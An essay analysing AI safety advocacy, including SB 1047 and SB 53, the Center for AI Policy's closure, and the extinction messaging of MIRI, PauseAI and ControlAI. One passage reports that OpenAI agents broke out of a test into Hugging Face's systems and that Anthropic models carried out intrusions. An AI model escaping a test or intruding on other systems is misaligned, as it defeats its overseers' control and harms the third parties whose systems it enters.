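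SB 53 also makes it harder to take Newsom's 2024 reasons at face value. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It therefore still excludes small, specialized models, and its duties still don't depend on whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. Two of Newsom's three criticisms of SB 1047 thus applied to SB 53 as well, yet he signed it. The burden on companies had changed most, which suggests that it mattered more to him than the size threshold.

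The defeat probably helped prepare the later law. The veto led to the expert group, whose report gave Newsom a basis for signing a bill. Wiener and the sponsors now had experience, allies and a text whose less controversial parts they could keep. After a fight over audits and liability, a disclosure law may also have looked moderate to companies that would have resisted it in 2023. The sponsors had wanted SB 1047 itself, though, and had not meant it as a bargaining position.

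Nobody knows whether a bill like SB 53 could have passed in 2024 without the fight over SB 1047. If it could, the sponsors lost a year by asking for more. Green-Lowe overlooks this possibility in defending SB 1047 on the grounds that there was no good alternative to trying. Leicht's warning was only partly right. The defeat did not discourage California from acting, but two years of work produced a disclosure law without SB 1047's audits or duty of care.

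## The Center for AI Policy: open lobbying that lost its funding

While SB 1047 was moving through California's legislature, the Center for AI Policy was asking Congress for a stricter law. Its model bill would have let a federal office stop a company from releasing an AI system if the office found the safety audit inadequate. SB 1047 did not require approval before release. The center, which said openly that it wanted binding rules to prevent catastrophes when most of the field was doing research, ran out of money in 2025.

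### From four volunteers to ten employees

Four volunteers launched the center in June 2023. None had worked in politics, and much of the team left soon after the center hired its first professionals that winter. Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had handled product safety cases, joined as legislative director and later took over the center.

In 2024 he had more trouble finding staff than money. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. He estimated that recruiting an employee took about 80 hours, while raising that person's pay for a year took about one hour. He hired people throughout 2024 and had ten employees by January 2025, though the center had averaged about six since its launch.

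The center published its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal more to Republicans. The revised version would require developers of the most advanced systems to hire private auditors, and a small government office would check the audits. The largest data centers would have to know who their customers were, and wholesalers would report large sales of AI chips. Groups of people who suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue. The government would also get emergency powers to act against an AI system that was escaping human control. Green-Lowe estimated that rules like these would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion.

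Green-Lowe left out a ban or pause on superintelligence research, although he thought an enforceable worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better than audits. When his staff raised a ban or pause with congressional aides, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting." When they talked about audits, the aides invited them back. This is useful evidence for the worry about credibility, because Green-Lowe was willing to discuss catastrophe openly. It is also consistent with Akash's finding that no policymaker complained to him about radical ideas, since an aide can lose interest in a request without holding it against the visitor.

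### What it did in Congress

According to Green-Lowe, by May 2025 the center had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events, published 14 research papers, and been quoted or featured in the press 46 times. He wrote that his staff met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. The 406 meetings average a little over 50 a quarter over nearly two years, and Congress has 535 members, so the center's two lobbyists could have met a few dozen important aides that often, but not most offices.

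Green-Lowe said three offices had accepted the center's edits to their AI bills, for example to give a safety office more power. None of the bills passed, and he would not name the offices because that would break Washington's norms. The center also publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organization listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million on ways for laboratories to check who is buying synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe thought it absurd that nobody else had endorsed such an uncontroversial bill, since Congress could take the silence to mean that experts saw no important risk.

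A former employee who later wrote about the center's closure was more cautious, saying "we don't really know" whether its work had an impact. The center had mostly been building relationships for a future crisis. Green-Lowe believed that Congress had been ready to act in the spring of 2023, but that the field had no concrete bill or network of advocates to offer it.

Congressional offices also asked the center which part of the public it represented, and Green-Lowe found that it lost credibility when it had no good answer. So even a group that worked mainly through private meetings needed some sign of public support. In February 2025 the center brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks to congressional staff, and Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour there. The center planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that fall but closed before it could.

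### What funders said

The Center for AI Policy's funding fell by more than half in 2025. In May, Green-Lowe asked the public for donations. The center had about $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month to keep its staff. According to its notice, it stopped most of its work in June and laid off most of its employees. It kept a small reserve to review federal bills confidentially and support its grassroots network. Restarting would have taken about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or at least about $900,000 in total.

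Green-Lowe named eight funders and donors who had turned him down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. He said none had given him a specific criticism. By his account, some told him that other projects looked more promising, some that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, and some that third parties had advised against funding the center. The funders don't seem to have published their own reasons.

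One person who replied to the appeal warned other donors not to assume that the funders had been timid, because funders often know things about a group that they can't say publicly, and informed critics usually want to stay anonymous. If every large funder has declined to support an organization, the person argued, a small donor should suspect that there is a reason. The warning is fair, but donors can't check the funders' judgment if the reasons stay private. The eight refusals could also reflect little more than one opinion if several of the funders relied on the same third party.

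The former employee's account partly supports the funders. People who knew the funding world told the employee that the center's own failings had mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. The center had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. Nobody the employee spoke to thought the center had done more harm than good. The employee believed in the center and wanted to see a successor, which makes the account's criticisms more credible than its praise.

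### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe thought the center's trouble was part of a wider pattern. In 2025, he argued for more lobbying and less research in a series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He based his argument partly on an estimate that US AI governance had 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

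He counted staff using organizations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, and classified them mostly by job title. Policy analysts and fellows counted as researchers, and government relations and communications employees counted as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organizations did. He left out government employees, most professors, people working on technical safety, and anyone who opposed all coordination on AI. He also left out his own ten employees, who he expected would soon need other jobs. Even if all ten had been advocates, including them would only have lowered the ratio of researchers to advocates to 3.1.

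He decided whom to include, and outsiders can't easily check his choices because he didn't publish the list. He explained that some organizations wanted to look like ordinary think tanks with many interests, and others feared attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. He thought this secrecy was a mistake, since an official with an urgent question about AI won't call a group that has hidden its interest in the subject.

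Segerie gave the same ratio of about 3.6 researchers to 1 advocate in 2026, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. His footnote cites Green-Lowe's count from a year earlier, 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates, so it doesn't independently confirm the ratio. He wanted at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many.

The ratio is also a poor measure of public campaigning, because a lobbyist who only meets Senate aides counts as an advocate, just like someone who organizes rallies. Fewer than 56 people must have been trying to mobilize the public, but Green-Lowe's published figures don't show how many fewer.

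### Why he thought the ratio was backwards

In Green-Lowe's view, companies have strong incentives to release dangerous AI, and only political pressure can change those incentives. Research helps by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates can use it. He compared the field to a building crew. One surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders, but if there is only one builder, a sixth surveyor adds almost nothing and would do better to learn carpentry.

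A simple formula shows what this argument assumes. Suppose a field's influence is A^a × R^r, where A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers, and a and r measure how much each kind of work matters. With a fixed number of staff, influence is greatest when R/A equals r/a. A ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate would then be right only if 1 percent more researchers added 3.6 times as much influence as 1 percent more advocates. Green-Lowe is sure that research matters less than advocacy, but nobody has measured either exponent.

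His comparison also leaves out government employees, even though officials and the fellows working in congressional offices use research directly. A good report can be useful even if few advocates promote it. But he also listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, and that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to decision-makers. If that list is right, more advocates or people to draft bills would probably have helped more than another set of proposals.

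Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives an example of research leading to a law. As the Soviet Union broke up, Ash Carter and others wrote a report on the danger from nuclear weapons. The president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped draft what became the Nunn-Lugar Act, which paid for dismantling weapons in former Soviet states. Nobody mobilized the public, so the example supports quiet work. It also supports part of Green-Lowe's argument, because after writing the report the group met with senators and Carter helped draft the bill, which is the work Green-Lowe thought the AI field was neglecting.

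### Possible reasons not to fund lobbying

The funders didn't explain their decisions about the center, so their reasons can only be inferred from other statements. One possible reason was doubt about which policies would help. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on how to respond to AI, or even on whether speeding up its development was good or bad. In 2023 he wrote that much had changed and listed policies that he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome.

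Green-Lowe found even that too hesitant. He thought researchers knew enough to say that a company should get a second opinion before releasing a billion-dollar model. He valued a life at $1 million and calculated that a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths was worth $1 trillion, far more than the rules would cost. His conclusion holds up even if it's very uncertain whether a law would help. If a law had a 51 percent chance of lowering the risk by that much and a 49 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, the average benefit would still be $20 billion. But funders compare a grant with other grants. His calculation is a good argument for passing a law, but it doesn't show that this center was the best place to spend $1.6 million a year.

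Funders also feared that lobbying could backfire by making AI partisan or by getting a bad law passed. Besides offering remedies for partisanship, Green-Lowe argued that calm, polite advocates rarely do harm. His answer on bad laws was less convincing. He had chosen to lobby Congress partly because it very rarely repeals laws, which would also make a mistake hard to undo. He said his bill created an office to keep its technical thresholds up to date. The former employee suggested adding an expiry date, which is the better safeguard because the law would end even if the agency enforcing it had failed.

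The results of lobbying are also hard to measure. Congress may do nothing about an issue for years, however good the advocates are. Green-Lowe therefore asked funders to judge the center by whether officials trusted it and came to it for advice. This is reasonable, but an ineffective group can also hold many meetings and explain that Congress is slow. Funders who can't measure results have to rely on reputation, which can change quickly. The center had benefited from its reputation in 2024, when donors gave large sums after a short call.

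Green-Lowe blamed the funders' staffing. He reviewed the published careers of people who worked on AI safety grants at five large funders and found the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and five political experts, counting partial experience as fractions. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after it decided against funding the center. The imbalance could well have biased the funders' decisions, but an experienced lobbyist might also have noticed the center's management problems sooner.

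Tax rules further limited the center's choice of funders because it was a 501(c)(4) organization, and many charitable funds can give such groups little or nothing. Manifund, a charity that passes donations on to projects, offered to commit at least $50,000 but wasn't sure it could handle the $400,000 that the center hoped to raise through it.

### Persuaded or unable to get money

Groups may have avoided public campaigns because they found the arguments for quiet work convincing. But since funders were reluctant to support campaigns, some groups may have disagreed with those arguments and been unable to pay for anything else. In that case, the field's silence would reflect the views of a few donors more than those of most of its members.

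In *lukeprog's quick takes*, posted under his forum name, Muehlhauser wrote that most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years." His examples included export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes. But he called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and he wanted people who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone to say so loudly and repeatedly. He still expected public argument to make only a small contribution.

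After the November 2024 election, Muehlhauser also said that Good Ventures, a large donor, had told Open Philanthropy it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said this hardly mattered in practice, because other donors had millions of dollars available and his team had found few good projects. A critic in the same discussion replied that Muehlhauser's team didn't know many of the people who could do such work, partly because of earlier choices by the two foundations. The critic also estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team.

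If the critic was right, a few people's preferences could discourage groups without anyone rejecting an application, because founders would avoid projects they expected the main donor to dislike. The training programs may have had a similar effect. According to the center's former employee, more than ten fellowships prepared people for AI safety research, but none prepared them to go directly into advocacy.

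Some funders did support groups that lobbied openly. Good Ventures gave a large sum to Americans for Responsible Innovation on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a separate funder, supported the Center for AI Policy more than once, as well as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had helped fund the Center for AI Policy, although forum commenters suspected that donors with stakes in AI companies avoided groups that wanted to slow those companies down.

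The timing also weakens the money explanation. The center's funding collapsed only in 2025, so its closure can't explain why groups stayed quiet in 2024, when it had trouble with hiring rather than money. Donors didn't stop it from running a mass campaign that year either, since its main plan was to persuade congressional staff.

Money probably mattered more before 2024, when donors were deciding which organizations to build and which skills to train people in. The two explanations also overlap, because the field had so few large donors. If the arguments for quiet work persuaded only the people who approved grants, groups that disagreed would still have had to start small or find money elsewhere.

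## ControlAI, MIRI and PauseAI: groups that spoke publicly about extinction

The Center for AI Policy left a pause out of its bill because congressional aides ended the conversation when its staff raised one. Three other groups called for a halt to the most advanced AI and gave extinction as the reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote and gave interviews, PauseAI held protests, and ControlAI asked legislators for meetings. If talking about extinction damages a group's credibility, it should have damaged theirs. But officials and the general public reacted to them quite differently, so a failure with one audience is weak evidence of how the other will react.

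### What the three groups chose

The goal of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy was to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems worldwide. Until governments were ready for that, MIRI asked them and the AI companies to install an "off-switch", meaning the agreements and controls over computing power that would let them halt dangerous work on short notice.

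Several people had urged MIRI's communications manager to make the group more diplomatic, stay inside the Overton window and preserve its credibility. MIRI declined because many organizations were already being diplomatic. It believed that many of their staff agreed with it in private but said something milder in public, so nobody was making the case candidly. It also thought that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them. Most importantly, MIRI thought officials would act on a request as large as a shutdown only if they had heard the full reason for it.

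This last reason is the strongest, but it applies to few groups. A group that wants to close down part of an industry has to talk about extinction, but one that wants only a reporting rule can leave it out, because an official can support such a rule without believing that AI might kill everyone.

One reader of MIRI's strategy objected that political experts advise caution even though they know audiences dislike political language. The reader thought MIRI had considered that blunt talk might not work, but had hardly considered that it might do harm by provoking a backlash or making AI partisan. A defender of MIRI replied that slowly building contacts and goodwill suits some problems but may not suit AI, where several governments would have to take drastic steps quickly. The reader expected more time and was less pessimistic, and so thought a strategy with unpredictable results was probably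 a bad bet. People who expect governments to cope have much more to lose from a backlash than people who expect disaster by default.

MIRI did less public communication in 2024 than its stated plans suggested. Its communications team had two people at the start of the year, according to MIRI's annual review. It left protests to others and put most of its effort into longer-term projects, including a book, a new website and an online reference. A team member, replying to a post by Roko (2024), said this shift was a large part of why 2024 had looked quieter from the outside than 2023. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025.

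PauseAI wants a global pause supervised by an international agency. Joseph Miller, who runs its British chapter, argues in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that only deep public support can overcome industry lobbying. He likes having the demand in the group's name because campaigners are always tempted to water down their message. If Elmore was right that people who understand AI safety tend to dislike protesting, PauseAI had to recruit elsewhere, and Miller says many of his members had never done grassroots campaigning.

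ControlAI started with short campaigns on Britain's AI safety summit, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes. In December 2024 it began writing to British lawmakers it had never met, offering to brief them on the risk of human extinction from AI. The person who devised the plan recalled that many policy experts had advised against it. They said politicians could not listen to talk of extinction or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and some recommended sticking to AI's current problems. ControlAI thought most lawmakers had simply never heard the argument, so getting their attention would be harder than persuading them.

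ControlAI worked much like the think tanks, through private meetings and prepared briefings. It differed only in its message and in asking for a public signature. This makes it a better test of how officials respond to warnings about extinction than PauseAI, whose message they can't easily separate from its protests.

### What British lawmakers signed

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports that 125 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. The other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time employees had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. Roughly half of the politicians they met who hadn't already backed the campaign signed afterward,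 and others signed without a meeting.

Two debates in the House of Lords followed. In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament (MP), proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order data centers or AI systems shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

The evaluation comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, and some ControlAI staff helped found that group. They declared this conflict openly. They compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and concluded that it was among the fastest. But their headline comparison mixes MPs, lords and members of smaller legislatures. Counting only MPs makes ControlAI look less unusual:

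| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 192 | about 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge (a referendum on the EU) | 87 | about 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask (a climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

The Big Ask asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little, and the People's Pledge had rich and well-connected backers. ControlAI started with no contacts, and few MPs knew its subject. Matching an established climate campaign from that start is still a good result, and much better than the experts had predicted.

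Critics on LessWrong thought the signatures proved little. One counted 35 MPs among the 112 lawmakers who had signed by then, and looked up what five of them had said about AI. One had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualized images or the climate effects of data centers. In February 2026, 33 MPs had signed a motion about chatbots and children, so perhaps a few dozen MPs will sign most things critical of AI. The critic also noted that the House of Lords debates several subjects every working day.

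Five lawmakers are a small sample, but the critic was checking the right thing. The statement's wording strengthens the critic's point. It attributes the warning about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads, so signatories don't have to predict extinction themselves. They then ask the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI. The statement's only bold claim is that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security."

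The success rate of about one half also applies only to politicians who chose to take a meeting. More than nine in ten British lawmakers have not signed. Some may have refused, others may have ignored the invitation, and others may never have received one. These possibilities have very different implications for how politicians in general react to the word "extinction".

ControlAI told its critics that experts had wrongly called the subject impossible to raise. This is a fair reply to the experts, who feared in 2024 that lawmakers would be ridiculed, because a lawmaker's signature is good evidence that they don't expect ridicule for signing. But it doesn't show much about whether they would make sacrifices for the cause, such as voting against their own party.

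PauseAI's British chapter had similar success with a milder request. In August 2025, 63 politicians signed its open letter criticizing Google DeepMind for failing to keep its safety commitments. Miller notes that the company gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access to its next major model a couple of months later. Because the letter did not call for a pause, the signatures don't show what those politicians thought of PauseAI's main demand.

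### Soares's case for courage

In the summer of 2025, Nate Soares offered American evidence in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argues that listeners take the risk of extinction seriously when speakers present it as a serious and widely shared worry, but dismiss it when speakers mention it as if they were ashamed of it.

At one dinner with an elected official, Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AI might help Iranians produce nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including that superintelligence would wipe out humanity in a process that could start within three years. In this story, the experts were more timid than the politician they were trying not to alarm. But Soares couldn't name the official, and others had suggested to him that politicians at such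 dinners say what their supporters want to hear.

The reactions to his book are better evidence, because he described whom he had asked. He thought he and Yudkowsky had approached only seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one was too busy. Most of the famous people he emailed without an introduction didn't answer, and most people working in AI declined to comment. Most elected officials also declined. Some praised the book privately, but none of the members of Congress who did would endorse it publicly.

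Their silence supports the other side, because those members had read or heard the argument and liked it, yet apparently thought that supporting it publicly would harm them in some way. Five endorsements out of seven show that former officials and security experts felt able to back a blunt book, while people who had to win elections were more careful.

Soares also disagreed with a friend who had helped write SB 1047. Soares had advised the drafters to name extinction openly and demand rules strong enough to address that risk. The friend thought the bill had failed because it was slightly too controversial, and that a weaker one might have passed. Soares thought politicians saw an ordinary attempt to regulate an ordinary industry, and that people who believed everyone would die looked suspicious when they asked for annual reports. He admitted that both he and his friend could fit the evidence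 to their existing beliefs. He also understated what the bill required, which was far more than annual reports. The later success of the weaker SB 53 fits the friend's explanation better.

In the forum discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one reader agreed that people who raise the danger should do so without shame, but not that they should always raise it. Another warned that treating a claim as obvious may make listeners who have never thought about it feel stupid or afraid to disagree. Soares accepted much of this. He used "courage" to mean naming the problem one really worries about, which a person can do politely. He and the friend also agreed that even if bluntness worked in 2025, that would not prove it would have worked in 2023.

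### What a loss of credibility would look like

Officials who sign a statement and then do nothing may still respect the people who wrote it. If ControlAI had lost credibility, lawmakers might withdraw their names, or offices that had met the group once might refuse a second meeting. Moderate groups might also find that officials stopped seeing them or using their drafts, and learn that ControlAI was the reason. Levin was worried about this last kind of damage, which is the hardest to detect because officials rarely explain why they didn't return a call.

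The clearest warning sign is ControlAI's lack of access to ministers. By lgonza's count, British ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, Google had 37 meetings, organizations from outside industry had 28 in total, and ControlAI had none. Ministers may have considered ControlAI too extreme, but the lack of meetings could also be because it concentrated on ordinary members of parliament and because ministers met few groups from outside industry.

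ControlAI has also gained access to lawmakers in North America. In about nine months, one employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers, and the equivalent of 1.2 employees met 18 members of the US Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices. Akash cautioned that staffers are polite to everyone, but the meetings at least show that offices kept agreeing to see a group that named extinction in its first email or meeting.

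### From a statement to a ban

In September 2026, Sobel introduced a more demanding proposal, a bill to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted it. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can displace or get around the human authorities in charge. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and that the government said a ban was not the right approach.

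Seventy is only somewhat fewer than the 93 Westminster signatures on the earlier statement, even though supporting a ban is a much bigger commitment. This weakens the idea that lawmakers had signed without noticing what they were supporting. But signing is still different from legislating. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and without government support this one is unlikely to get far beyond its second reading, due on 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The government also rejected the milder idea of a power to switch AI off in an emergency, so the call for a ban had not yet made that proposal acceptable.

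ControlAI can't take credit for all 70 names either. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had then disclosed intrusions by its own models. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British bill and a similar American one, announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, to growing fear of systems escaping human control. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's head, Miotti, writes that his group had spent months showing its own draft bill to congressional offices of both parties.

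Burnham has since told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. But he cited the government's AI Security Institute, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and nothing in his remarks connects them with ControlAI.

Evidence from before the summer incidents is therefore more useful. In February 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of the House of Lords, called for an international moratorium on superintelligence. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (Hunt, 2026) named ControlAI among those demanding a prohibition and quoted a warning that AI might destroy all life on earth. At least one experienced politician was therefore willing to use the most extreme version of the argument under his own name months before news of the incidents made it easier.

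### What moves the public to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a preregistered, randomized trial to test which AI harms make people want to act. It measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms. The results appear in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety.

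| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scale is relative. If so, the 14 for extinction doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act, and the table shows the order of the harms better than the size of the effect. The researchers also gave participants a real petition for AI regulation, and over a quarter signed it.

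In its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned to show eight different messages to separate groups and measure both stated intentions and actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. If the final trial kept eight versions, about 430 people saw each one. That is enough to detect a large difference, such as the one between the environment and extinction, but harms ranked next to each other could easily switch places in another sample.

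Other tests had similar results. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, and extinction was the weakest theme. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own death and underestimate exponential growth. Extinction by AI is also unconnected to most people's lives, whereas a parent can picture a child confiding in a chatbot. In the United States, Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommended starting with current harms and leaving the threat from AI itself until last. Its respondents supported government testing of AI, a "kill switch" and four other measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

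Engagious' finding counts against MIRI's third reason, at least for voters, who will apparently support fairly strong rules without accepting the argument about extinction. However, none of the six measures was a worldwide shutdown, and MIRI never claimed that modest rules needed the full argument.

The trials also measure what moves the average adult, but a protest group can manage with far fewer people. One of Miller's hopes is for 10,000 dedicated volunteers who would visit their MPs and flood newspapers with calls, much as the American sugar industry mobilizes its workers. That is about one British adult in 5,500. A trial of 3,467 people would on average include less than one of them, so it can't show whether extinction is a good message for finding such people. The trial is much more relevant to Miller's other hope, a mass movement, and its result is discouraging. PauseAI has partly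 adapted to this. Miller presents job losses and autonomous weapons as stepping stones toward extinction, within a single range of dangers.

ControlAI's mailing list gives a rough idea of what a committed minority can do. It has over 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers had sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. ControlAI's staff won over about half the politicians they met. The emails may have made some of those meetings easier to arrange, but the extinction message has so far worked far better in meetings with a few hundred politicians than through the public.

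Another objection to talking about extinction is that it distracts people from harms that are already happening, a complaint Zoe Lofgren had made about SB 1047. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. This is strong evidence against the objection as it applies to the public. But legislators have limited time, and a debate on superintelligence takes an afternoon they could have spent on deepfakes.

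### How many people marched

PauseAI's protests were tiny in 2024. A commenter on Miller's report recalled about 20 people at each of the London protests in November 2023 and May 2024, and perhaps 75 at one outside Google DeepMind in June 2025. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and other groups marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in London. Miller put the crowd at around 300 and called it the largest protest purely about the risks of AI. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, written by a participant, also gives an estimate of about 300. A volunteer quoted in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands", which is hard to believe because one of the organizers claimed 300.

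Miller says that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months, which matches growth from 20 people to 300 in 27 months. But PauseAI organized the march with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on AI's existing harms, and he says each group brought half the marchers. If only PauseAI's 150 are counted, attendance doubled about every nine months. Another participant thought Pull the Plug had brought three times as many people as PauseAI, which would mean PauseAI brought about 75, no more than the previous summer.

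*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the 300 marchers with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, where over 1,800 people signed against a proposed data center and stopped it. Signing is much easier than marching, so a fairer comparison is PauseAI's own petition before the AI summit in India, which had 1,000 signatures from several countries, according to PauseAI Global's *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* (2026). The town's petition still drew more signatures, and it had a local decision to influence.

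The alliance with Pull the Plug made the march bigger but its message less clear. The march's official aim was to get the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to support a pause in principle, but to some participants it felt more like a general left-wing protest against big technology companies. PauseAI deliberately stays out of party politics, but it can't control how a crowd looks when half or more of the people came for something else.

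### When radicals help moderates

Even an unpopular protest can help a cause through the radical flank effect. Radicals can make moderate demands look reasonable. They can also draw attention to an issue, and moderate groups can then offer politicians a more acceptable response. But people may come to dislike the whole movement because of its most extreme members.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. Most of the public disliked the roadblocks, and the group declared that it had failed. But according to Social Change Lab's research, the group made insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups gained influence and won policy changes. Governments may also have had other reasons to act, so the protests probably deserve only part of the credit.

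Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies in which participants judged disruptive climate activists to be less moral than moderate ones, identified with them less and gave their group less support. Support for the wider cause may not fall in the same way. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey about 2,000 people at a time before, during and after a wave of disruptive climate protests, and its report, *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*, found no loss of support. Surveys taken weeks apart can't separate the effect of the protests from that of other news, but they would probably have caught a sharp backlash.

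Radicals can help moderates only if people see the two as separate. A driver stuck behind a roadblock may still support a charity that asks for insulation grants, but not if the charity seems to belong to the same movement as the protesters. This separation is hard for AI safety groups because they are few, they share donors and online forums, and outsiders call all of them "doomers". Levin's stories about "bombing datacenters" are consistent with officials being unable to tell the groups apart. PauseAI's British chapter does both radical and moderate work, marching and sending memos to MPs. The 63 politicians who signed its letter don't seem to have minded, though its largest protest by then had been so small that many of them may not have heard of it.

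The danger is greatest with violence. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from an activist, said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. PauseAI also bans illegal acts, which gives it a clear way to distance itself from someone who breaks the law. A think tank that has never mentioned PauseAI in public has no such rule to cite, and may have to explain the difference for the first time to an official who has just read about the threat.

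## The 2025 vote on state AI laws and who defends AI safety in politics

AI safety policy groups have won signatures from lawmakers, edits to draft bills and a reporting requirement in an executive order. Gains like these can disappear when new people take office, as the reporting requirement did on Trump's first day. At the start of 2025, almost nobody outside government would have fought to protect such gains. But that summer, a broad alliance stopped Congress from blocking state AI laws. Most of its members joined for reasons other than catastrophic risks, so people in the field disagree about how far AI safety can rely on them.

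### Why reforms without a constituency come undone

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens after Congress passes ambitious reforms meant to benefit the general public at the expense of well-organized interests. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered tax rates and closed loopholes to pay for the cuts. It had support from both parties, but an ordinary taxpayer gained very little from the closing of any one loophole, while the industry that had used it wanted it back. In the following years, Congress opened many new loopholes. A 1996 law was supposed to wean farmers off subsidies, but when crop prices fell, Congress voted for emergency payments, and in 2002 it brought back subsidies tied to prices.

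Airline deregulation lasted. The 1978 law led to the closing of the agency that had controlled fares and routes, so airlines that disliked competition had no regulator to ask for protection. Airlines also built networks around hub airports, assuming the new rules would stay. Patashnik concluded that a reform is more likely to last if it breaks up old institutions and gives people or companies a reason to invest in the new arrangement.

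Such a constituency can be small, since a few airlines were enough. Biden's reporting duty had none, because it gave AI companies extra work and no income, and no other business depended on it. SB 1047's yearly outside audits might have done better, because auditing firms would have had a reason to defend them.

Even a constituency that lawmakers create on purpose may not be enough to protect a policy. Democrats filled their 2022 climate law with tax credits for clean energy and factories, and much of the investment went to Republican districts. In July 2025, a Republican Congress still ended or shortened many of the credits.

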